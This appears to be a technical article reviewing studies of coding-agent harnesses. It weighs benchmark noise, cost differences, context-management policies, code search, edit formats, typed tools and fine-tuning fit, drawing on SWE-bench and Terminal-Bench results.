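On 45 tasks, a harness's advantage would often go undetected even if it solved every task on which the two runs' results differed, because some pairs of runs differ on fewer than six tasks. Liu and Han put the chance of detecting such an advantage at 62%.

For larger sets, if two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, chance alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about √(dn) tasks. A real lead has to be about 2.8 times that size to be detected four times in five. With 445 tasks and d = 0.14, that is 22 tasks, or 5 points (the exact calculation gives 5.2). Detecting a 2-point lead with one run per harness would take about 2,700 tasks, more than five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Repeating the runs reduces the number of tasks needed because it averages out some of the random variation in each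 attempt.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on some published rankings. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ranks 12 harness configurations, all running Kimi K3, from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 trials, so the top and bottom are five passes apart. If a rerun would change 13% of outcomes here too, the number of passes in a single run has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.13 ÷ 2), or 1.4. The best and worst of 12 identical harnesses would then finish about 4.6 passes apart on average, so the ranking is very weak evidence about which harness solves more.

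### Where the harness did matter

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by 8 points and mini-SWE-agent by 9. The most likely cause is the limit on the length of a single reply. In 34 OpenCode trials, the model reached the limit while still reasoning, which ended the run. All but one of those trials failed, and 32 left the code unchanged. Replies in Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 trials, but Claude Code nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at that point.

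To test this explanation, Liu and Han left out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit, which roughly halved the deficit, to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Raising OpenCode's limit fourfold on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). They also reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a reply was cut off, with and without the prompt that Claude Code uses to continue a reply. OpenCode passed 63% of the trials with the prompt and 59% without it. The 59% is surprisingly high for tasks that had all failed the first time, and it means that whether a reply gets cut off is partly chance. The reply limit probably explains about half of OpenCode's deficit, but these tests don't prove it.

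With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent. It passed 27 of the hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. It was the largest difference in 21 comparisons on the hard set, and the largest of many estimates is usually too high. On the larger set, OpenCode led by less than 2 points. Over all 490 tasks, its lead was about 3 points, which is still useful.

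The lead on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also changed what the study suggests about OpenCode. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported on an earlier version with five models, in which OpenCode's deficit was the only harness effect on pass rate that stood out from the noise. It was reasonable to conclude from this that OpenCode was the weakest of the three harnesses. Liu and Han then extended the study to seven models, and OpenCode scored best with two of them on the hard tasks.

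### Differences in cost

With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Claude Code averaged 88 steps per task at about 75,000 input tokens per step, or 6.6 million tokens per task. mini-SWE-agent averaged 80 steps at 46,000 tokens (3.7 million), and OpenCode averaged 55 steps at 35,000 (1.9 million). Over both runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode cost 1.36.

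These totals depend on how much fixed text the harness sends with every call, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends the most fixed text and also appears to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took so many more steps in mini-SWE-agent, the barest harness, that it used the most tokens there. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set.

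Providers usually charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier prompt, because they can serve it from a cache. Liu and Han applied one vendor's discount to another vendor's model and found that the harnesses stayed in the same order. Comparing costs is harder when the cache works better for some harnesses than for others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the same job on the same model and found that it cost $0.08 through a small harness called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code at list prices, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from its cache. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as pi, at comparable success rates. In that study, Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text and took 2 to 7 times as many turns.

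The cost difference between harnesses can therefore exceed three to four times. A team choosing between harnesses will often detect a cost difference of this size in a short trial, but could need thousands of tasks to establish a difference of a few points in pass rate.

### Other controlled comparisons

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model performs better in its vendor's own harness than in a neutral one. Most of the 80 tasks came from the private code of Arjmandi's company, and the rest came from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task twice in its vendor's harness and twice in deepagents, which works with any vendor's models.

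Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 10.0 points worse to 7.5 points better in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, with an interval from 4.4 points worse to 6.9 points better in OpenAI's. Neither comparison showed a vendor advantage, but the intervals don't rule out a sizeable one. The 80 tasks included every task on which the two vendors' agents had disagreed in an earlier screening, so they aren't a typical sample of the company's work.

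With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 company tasks but 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems, which left it about 1.2 points behind on average across all 80. A test of whether the harness effect differed between the two kinds of task gave p = 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and a 23.7-point lead on 19 problems is only about 4.5 problems. The difference needs to be confirmed in a new test before anyone uses it to choose a harness.

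The neutral harness was clearly slower. With Claude Opus 4.8, it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one run for Anthropic's harness. A longer limit might have raised the neutral harness's score, since the grader accepted the unfinished work in only 11 of those 32 runs.

Its costs are less certain. Based on recorded tokens, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task on Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much on GPT-5.5. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record, and the Opus ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness the missing spending came from. Arjmandi withdrew earlier, higher ratios after discovering that the study's software counted cached tokens twice for the neutral harness.

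Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with one run each on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus the harnesses solved 48%, 50% and 50%, and with MiniMax M2.5 they solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% interval from zero to 18 points, and without reruns we can't tell how much of it would have appeared between two runs of the same harness.

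Vats and Golev's most quoted result, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is hard to believe because Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Goose's reported total with Qwen 3.6 Plus is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, and the instructions, file list and history that the model needs on each turn should take up far more than that. Vats and Golev accept that accounting differences may contribute to the gap, but they consider the ratio sound. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals both include cached tokens, is 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

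### The case for real effects

Nearly all of these results are compatible with findings of large harness effects. The studies mostly compare finished products whose developers have already fixed the obvious faults, so they provide little evidence about the gain from replacing a bad harness with a good one. The largest published improvements, including OpenClaw's 54-point gain, came from that kind of change. Devstral-2's gap of nearly 29 points between harnesses also persisted over ten runs in each.

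The limits in these tests also seldom affected the results. mini-SWE-agent does nothing to stop a long history from overflowing the context window, and in one run with Qwen3.8-27B it failed 11 of the 45 hard tasks for that reason. The other two harnesses solved only three of those 11, so better context management would have gained little. But *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that context management matters more as the window shrinks, and Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 in a window of about 20,000 tokens.

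Liu and Han's task sets are too small to rule out differences of less than about 5 points for most single models. A larger study, *From Evidence to Action* (2026), found differences of roughly that size. It ran 570 cases three times each, covering general tool use as well as programming. A DeepSeek model did 4.4 points better in DeepSeek's own harness than in Inspect, a general testing framework, while a GLM model did 6.8 points worse in its vendor's harness than in Inspect. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

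Many small improvements, each too small to detect, could still add up to a large one. The comparison between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is some evidence against this, because it measures the combined effect of many design decisions, and on average they made almost no difference to the pass rate. But that average comes from the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three harnesses passed 358 of the 391 tasks they completed, so there were few on which a better harness could have helped. Features meant for longer jobs had little chance to help on the easier tasks, and the 45 harder tasks are too few to reveal a gain of a few points.

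## How does the choice of what the model sees change what it solves?

The longer a job runs, the more the harness has to decide about what the model sees. The model retains nothing between calls, so a simple harness sends the whole history each time, including every file the agent has read and every test log. Suppose the first prompt is 5,000 tokens long and each step adds 1,500. The 80th call sends about 124,000 tokens, and the 80 calls together send about 5.1 million, because each call resends all the earlier steps. A few steps later, the history no longer fits in a 128,000-token context window.

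Most of this text is tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) measured it at about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a lower share, 56%, for GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. The model's own tool calls made up another 28%. These can be long because a call that writes a file contains the whole file.

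When an agent's history no longer fits in the model's context window, the simplest harnesses end the run, even if the patch is unfinished. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, includes agents with no protection against this overflow. With a 32,000-token window, half of their runs on SWE-bench Verified ended within 20 to 30 turns, and most stopped while the agent was still looking for the relevant code.

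A long history could also hurt performance even when it fits in the context window, because models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input. Shortening the history might therefore help in that case too, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Stubs, recall and summaries

The simplest remedy is to replace old tool output with a one-line note of how much text the harness removed. The model can still see which command it ran and can run it again.

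With recall, the harness also saves the removed text outside the window and gives the model a tool for fetching it. Recall is most useful for something the agent can't reproduce, such as a test log from before an edit.

To summarise the history, a harness makes an extra call to a model, which condenses the oldest part. Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model to include the goal, the files touched, the work done and pending, the errors, the current state and the next step. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands and Gemini CLI summarise once the history passes a token threshold, as Codex does. Of the agents surveyed, only Gemini CLI then has the model check whether the summary lost anything critical.

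All of these methods except recall discard text before anyone knows which parts will matter. *KVMem* (2026) formally describes how two different histories can have the same summary, because the summary drops information. Suppose a configuration file sets a timeout of 30 seconds in one history and 60 in the other, and the summary mentions only that the agent read the file. If a later step depends on the timeout, no model, however capable, can work it out from the summary. A coding agent can recover the timeout by rereading the file, which takes one extra step, but it can't recover a user's remark or its own reasoning that way. Most coding agents also build each summary on the previous one, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that further rounds can only discard more.

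*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which an agent lost a decision it had made. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B in a harness called Pi, had worked out how to do what the user wanted, but Pi shortened the history before the agent had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before that point, 35 times with each of three shortening methods. Their method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, and reduces tool calls to a signature. The agent stuck to its plan about twice as often with this method as with Pi's standard summary or another rule-based tool. With no shortening, it stuck to the plan in all 15 runs. They chose this session because the agent had lost its plan, so the results don't measure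 how often such losses happen in ordinary work.

### One harness in 176 settings

Fan and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch each remedy on or off. They tested four models (Nemotron-3 in sizes of 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 under five policies: no management, stubs, stubs with recall, summaries, and all three remedies together. They ran each policy with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, which makes 160 settings. Another 16 settings tested planning and tools. They ran each task once per setting, with at most 300 steps.

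The combined policy works in stages, with thresholds set as shares of the usable window. If all 128,000 tokens are usable, the harness does the following on each turn:

1. It adds the model's latest reasoning, action and result to the history, along with any old output that the model asked to recall.
2. It marks off the text it will leave alone. This is the opening instructions and task, plus the most recent turns, up to 30% of the window (38,400 tokens) and never fewer than two turns.
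3. If the history has reached 60% of the window (76,800 tokens), it saves the bulky tool outputs in the middle part elsewhere and puts stubs in their place.
4. If the history is still at 85% or more (108,800 tokens), it has the model fold the oldest events of the middle part into a running summary.

If the harness first reserves the 16,384 tokens it allows for a reply, each threshold is about 13% lower.

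A history that has just reached 77,000 tokens might have 5,000 in the opening and 38,400 in the recent turns, which leaves 33,600 in the middle. If 84% of the middle is bulky tool output, replacing that output with stubs removes about 28,000 tokens and brings the history down to 49,000. At 1,500 tokens a step, the agent can take another 18 steps before the history reaches the first threshold again. The harness needs a summary only when so much of the model's own text has built up that stubs no longer free enough room.

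The table gives average pass rates over the four models, with the four managed policies averaged together.

| Window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified, no management | SWE-bench Verified, managed | Gain in points | Gain on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10% | 46% | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 34% | 50% | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 45% | 51% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 48% | 51% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

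Overflow explains most of this pattern. Without management, the agents overflowed on 78.7% of SWE-bench tasks with the smallest window and 8.7% with the largest. On Terminal-Bench, the share fell from 61.0% to 12.1%. The managed agents never overflowed. Management mainly let the agents work for longer, since managed and unmanaged agents searched, edited and tested in similar proportions at the same point in a run.

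Context overflow can reverse the ranking of models. In the 32,000-token window with no context management, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of SWE-bench tasks and the smallest solved 9.4%. The largest model normally takes more turns per task, so it probably filled the window sooner. With stubs, the largest solved 51.4% and the smallest 20.6%. In the 128,000-token window, the largest Nemotron model still gained about 6 points from context management, while Mistral gained almost nothing.

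The choice among the four managed policies mattered much less. In the largest window, their SWE-bench pass rates were within 3 points of one another for every model. Reruns of a single agent can differ by that much, so these results can't establish which policy solves the most tasks.

The models hardly used recall. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called it. Average use fell from about one call every two tasks with the smallest window to fewer than one every hundred tasks with the largest. Adding recall to stubs raised the pass rate in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. The likely reason is that rereading a file is just as easy as calling recall.

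Management often raised the cost per task, because agents that would have stopped early kept working. In the smallest window, Mistral cost $0.87 per SWE-bench task without management and $2.04 under the combined policy. But Mistral solved five times as many tasks under the combined policy, so the cost per solved task fell from about $6.90 to $3.20. The combined policy was the cheapest managed policy on average for seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark. With stubs alone, the history stays near the limit of a small window, so every call is long. For the largest Nemotron model in the 32,000-token window, stubs alone cost $2.57 per task, compared with $1.45 for the combined policy.

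### Shortening old output in a tight window

Lewis tested a more gradual rule in a smaller context window. The original harness sent the full history and stopped the run when the history no longer fit. The modified harness began shortening old tool outputs once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest outputs whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones. The length limit halved each time an output's age doubled. In one Django run, the harness eventually cut a tool output from 26,684 characters to 512.

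All the runs below used the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and allowed 480 seconds per attempt.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |

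In the first row, 34 tasks were solved only with shortening and five only without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in the 43,008-token window and with Nemotron are less certain (p = 0.06 for each). The gain disappeared in the widest window, where fewer than 1% of runs hit the limit. The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Shortening raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window, but with ample room the original harness solved 101 and the changed one 99.

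Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the widest, and shortening recovered 29 of them. The comparison is rough because Lewis tested the windows at different times, but it suggests that a larger window is still better than good management of a small one.

In the smallest window, the changed harness made about twice as many model calls (6,517 against 3,280) and sent about twice as many tokens, since the original runs had stopped early, so the gain is not purely one of efficiency. The changed harness also included safeguards against bad commands and a detector that prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed step. Lewis tested these changes only as a package. On FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, the package raised the average share of target tests passed from 23.9% to 30.7% in the widest window, where overflow can't be the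 reason, but the number of tasks fully solved stayed at five out of 183.

### Finding the right code

The harness also affects which code enters the history. One version of Django has about 367,000 lines, probably several million tokens, so the agent has to pick out the few files that matter.

With text search, the agent looks for a word or pattern using a command such as `grep` and gets back the matching lines. This needs no preparation and always reflects the current code, but the agent has to guess the words the code uses. BM25, a ranked version, sorts whole files by how well they match and gives more weight to rare words.

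A repository map lists the files, classes and functions and shows how they connect, for example which function calls which. A program can build it from the code without a language model. The map helps when the name in the bug report leads to one function but the fault is in another function that the first one calls.

Search by meaning uses a model that turns each passage of code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related passages get similar numbers. The search converts the query the same way and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. This can find code that shares no words with the query, but it requires building an index of the embeddings and keeping it up to date.

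Which search method works better can depend on a few words in the query. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one change to the Python library pandas in two ways. When the description used the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and search by meaning ranked it seventh. With the original title, which began with "DOC", BM25 favored documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while search by meaning ranked it first.

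Search by meaning usually has a clear lead over keyword search on benchmarks, but Xue and colleagues traced much of that lead to how testers set up BM25, a keyword search method. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the lead on their 472 SWE-bench queries was 0.121 when BM25 searched short pieces of files and 0.034 when it searched whole files. When a language model first added likely function and file names to the query, BM25 led by 0.081. A coding agent can do something similar when it chooses its own search terms, which may be why agents do well with plain `grep`.

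They then gave one model four kinds of search on the same 96 tasks and counted how often it edited exactly the right set of files. It did so on 13 tasks with an ordinary command line, 14 with search by meaning, 16 with BM25, and 17 with a program that chose between search by meaning and BM25. No difference was statistically significant. On a 30-task subset, changing the model (and in one case its reasoning setting) moved the share of tasks with exactly the right files edited from 3% to 30%. They didn't run the tests, so the results measure only whether the model found the right files to edit.

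An earlier version of this experiment left the project's later history in place, the same leak as in Claw-SWE-Bench. The command line looked best in that version, with 33% of 30 tasks solved. When Xue and colleagues removed the later history, the command line's score fell to 13%, while BM25's stayed at 17%.

Showing the agent how code connects has a small but more consistent benefit. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added code comments listing what each function calls and what calls it. Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex, read these comments as it located code with its usual text search. Its top five guesses included every function that needed changing on 85.4% of 274 SWE-bench Lite tasks, up from 83.2% without the comments. On SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 61.9% to 63.1%. The agent took about 1.5 fewer steps per task but read 9 to 10%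 more tokens.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether better guesses led to more fixes. On the 80 Verified tasks where the two versions guessed differently, a repair agent fixed 48 using the guesses made with comments and 38 using those made without them. If nothing changed on the remaining 420 tasks, the overall gain is 2 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, richer comments that also traced data and settings used 19% more tokens than the simple ones and did not help find more of the functions.

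In a 20-task pilot, Lin and colleagues had offered the agent similar information through an optional tool, but the agent mostly kept using `grep`. The models in Fan and colleagues' study neglected recall in the same way. A harness builder who wants the model to use certain information is probably safer putting it in text the model will read anyway.

### When shortening helps, saves money or wastes it

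Whether shortening the history helps depends on how long the job is relative to the window, so even a large window can be too small. Nguyen and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 speed up programs for graphics chips over as many as 200 steps. With a 256,000-token window and no shortening, 98% of runs filled the window before step 200, half of them by about step 99, and the final programs averaged 1.30 times the speed of the standard version. When the harness cut the history at 128,000 tokens, the average was 2.23 times, and it reached 3.58 times after 400 steps.

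When a task fits in the context window, shortening the history mainly lowers cost. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared full histories with two ways of shortening them, hiding old tool output and summarizing, on SWE-bench Verified with five combinations of model and reasoning setting. Hiding tool output more than ten turns old roughly halved the cost in four of the five and usually changed the pass rate by less than 3 percentage points. Summaries did about as well in most cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, which solved 40.4% of tasks with the full history, 36.4% with old output hidden and 31.4% with summaries.

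Nguyen and colleagues' method, which cuts text by fixed rules and never rewrites it, also kept pass rates close to those with full histories. With Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 73.9% with the full history, 73.3% with a 32,000-token limit and 71.9% with a 16,000-token limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 59.2% to 61.4% with the 16,000-token limit, but that difference is within the variation between runs. The cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.19.

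Shortening the history too much can raise costs and reduce the number of tasks solved. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered the limit on Terminal-Bench to 8,000 tokens and used summaries, the cost rose to $0.60 per task, more than with the full history, and the pass rate fell to 43.0%.

Shortening the prompt too often also wastes money, because it forfeits the discount on cached input. For the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, new input cost five to six times as much as cached input, and the discount applies only up to the first change in the prompt. If a harness cuts a cached prompt from 60,000 tokens to 30,000 by removing text near the beginning, and new input costs five times as much, that call costs about 2.5 times as much as sending the longer prompt unchanged. A harness that makes one large cut and then leaves the history alone soon recovers the extra cost, but one that drops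 the oldest text at every step keeps incurring it. On SWE-bench Verified, dropping the oldest text at every step cost 7 to 9% more than sending the full history.

Changing the history can prevent the reuse of cached text, which may affect Fan and colleagues' cost ranking. They list a single input price for each model, with no discount for cached text, and their combined policy changes the history more often than occasional summaries would. In Nguyen and colleagues' chip-programming test, adding frequent clearing of old tool output to summarising raised the cost per problem from $8.10 to $12.84.

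A team can check its logs for the share of runs that end at the context limit. If many do, the agent will probably solve more tasks with better context management. If almost none do, the team should judge a new context management policy mainly by its cost, using the provider's actual price for cached input.

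## How do tools, plans and checks change what it solves?

After finding the right code, an agent has to change it. The model describes the change and the harness applies that description by fixed rules, so a model can work out the right fix and still fail to make it.

### Why a correct fix can fail as an edit

The Django username bug is a good example, because the faulty line appears twice in one file, in two different classes:

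```
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

Both copies need `\Z` in place of `$`. The model could output the whole file again with both changes. That makes it clear where the changes go, but it uses many tokens on a long file, and the model may alter other lines by accident.

Claude Code and most other harnesses use search and replace. The model quotes the old text and supplies the new text. If it quotes only the faulty line, the harness finds two matches and rejects the edit. Some tools have a setting that replaces every match, which would work here but would do damage if only one copy were wrong. Otherwise, the model has to quote a neighbouring line too and make one edit per class:

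```
old:  class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
          regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
new:  class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
          regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The old text has to match the file exactly, including the spaces at the start of each line.

Codex uses OpenAI's own patch format, called `apply_patch`. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add:

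```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: django/contrib/auth/validators.py
@@ class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
@@ class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
*** End Patch
```

The model still has to copy the old lines, and it also has to get the headers and markers right.

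Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposed a format called hashline that avoids the copying. When the model reads a file, the harness puts a line number and a short code in front of each line. The code is computed from the line's content (the ones below are made up):

```
10:a3|    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
20:a3|    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

To replace lines `10:a3` and `20:a3`, the model outputs only their codes and the new text. If the file has since changed, the codes will probably no longer match, in which case the harness rejects the edit.

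Search and replace can fail even when the edit is written without mistakes. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program that was given the correct changes wrote them as 97 edits. Eleven of the search-and-replace versions failed, all because the search text occurred more than once in the document. Unified diffs, the line-numbered format that Git uses, never failed but took 43% more tokens. Models handle unified diffs less well than that program did. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), unified diffs lowered the pass rate by 2.2 points with DeepSeek V3 and 4.0 with DeepSeek R1, while search and replace did about as well as rewriting the file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports a similar drop and attributes it to the unchanged lines in unified diffs.

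An edit can also go wrong without an error message. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit meant for one function call that the harness applies to every matching call. The paper's harness rejects ambiguous edits and gives the model the reason. After each successful edit, it returns a list of the changed lines.

### Bölük's test of edit formats

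Bölük compared patches, search and replace, and hashline on 16 models (the article's title says 15). For each task, he took a file from React, a JavaScript library, and planted a small bug, such as a flipped true/false value or a missing early return. The model got a plain-English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. An attempt succeeded if the final file matched the original. There were 180 tasks, each run three times.

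Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. They failed 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Grok Code Fast 1 improved the most, solving 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast's output fell by 61% because it stopped using tokens on retries.

The tenfold gain for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from dropping a format that OpenAI designed for its own models and that few people would choose for Grok. Hashline did at least as well as search and replace for most models, but its advantage there was much smaller. Bölük reports that Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3% with Hashline was 5.0 points above Google's own method. With 540 attempts per format, that lead is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

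These tasks test little besides editing, because the bugs are tiny and the sample description names both the file and the function, so the model hardly has to search. On a real bug report, many failures happen before the first edit, and a better edit format can't prevent them. All the files came from one JavaScript project, and Bölük develops both the format and the harness he tested it in.

*Hashline vs Replace*, a small retest by another developer, nwyin, found no overall advantage for hashline. Three models each attempted 20 tasks in each of three languages, for a total of 60 attempts per language. On Python, they solved 50 with search and replace and 41 with hashline. On TypeScript, they solved 48 with each. On Rust, they solved 45 with search and replace and 47 with hashline. The hashline runs were older, so other changes to the harness may have affected the comparison. nwyin also argues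 that the harness Bölük used gave models feedback from a code checker, which could have affected Bölük's results.

nwyin also looked at why 20 edits had failed. About 11 quoted text that wasn't in the file, and about eight included the line numbers that the harness displays beside the code. Only one had the kind of stray space that people often blame. A harness that tolerates small spacing errors would therefore have rescued almost none of them.

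Some harnesses vary the format by model. Aider has 13 formats and chooses one based on the model's listed properties, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses. Bölük cites Aider's tests, in which changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. A current model already using a format it handles properly would probably gain a few points at most from a better one.

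### Typed tools or a bare command line

A typed tool has a name and a fixed set of arguments. An edit tool, for example, takes a file path, the old text and the new text. Fan and colleagues compared typed tools with a bare command line in their study of 176 harness settings. The full version had the command line plus typed tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The other version dropped these typed tools but kept the command line and the tools for planning and recall. Both used a 128,000-token context window.

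| Model | SWE-bench Verified, typed tools | SWE-bench Verified, command line only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, typed tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Typed tools raised the weakest model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 15.0 points and lowered the largest Nemotron model's by 3.6. When the harness offered only a command line, the weakest model often tried to call tools it had learned in training but no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Much of its deficit therefore came from calls the harness couldn't carry out. A harness that translated those calls into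 shell commands might have recovered some of the lost runs, but Fan and colleagues didn't test that.

The largest Nemotron model could combine several operations in one command. Without typed tools, it made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified, and its largest edit in a typical run was 54 lines instead of 18. The cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. The saving is better established than the gain in pass rate, since the pass rate can differ by nearly 3.6 points between two runs of the same agent.

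Model strength alone doesn't explain the pattern. Mistral solved more SWE-bench tasks than any Nemotron model when it had typed tools, but its score fell 23.2 points without them. About a third of its runs with only a command line ended before it had edited a file, compared with 1.2% when it had the tools. On Terminal-Bench, it did slightly better without them. It carried out 72% of its actions there through the command line even when it had the full set, so removing the typed tools changed less of how it worked.

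The typed tools came with their own instructions, a rule that the model must read a file before editing it, and an automatic check for errors after each Python edit. Any of these, rather than the tools themselves, could account for part of the difference. On Terminal-Bench, only the weakest model's result was statistically significant.

These results help explain why Claude Code did little better on average than the bare mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's study. A model that writes shell commands well has little need for special tools. GPT-4 Turbo apparently did need them, since it gained 7 points from SWE-agent's commands in 2024.

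### The fit between a model's training and its tools

Developers often fine-tune open models on recorded agent sessions, and most public collections of these sessions come from one harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured how well such models perform in other harnesses. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two fine-tuned models and their original versions.

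| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, fine-tuned from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score drops 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode can't parse the format of the model's tool calls, which leaves most runs with no usable action.

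Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gap, because scores varied less across harnesses before fine-tuning. The evidence for this is mixed. Qwen3-32B keeps 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent before fine-tuning and 71% after, so fine-tuning made the proportional drop smaller. The Nebius model does fit their account, because it keeps 41% of its score in another harness, while the model it came from keeps 56%. Fine-tuning also raised the pass rate in every harness in the table except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, so the Nebius model still outperforms the original after changing harness, though it loses much of its gain.

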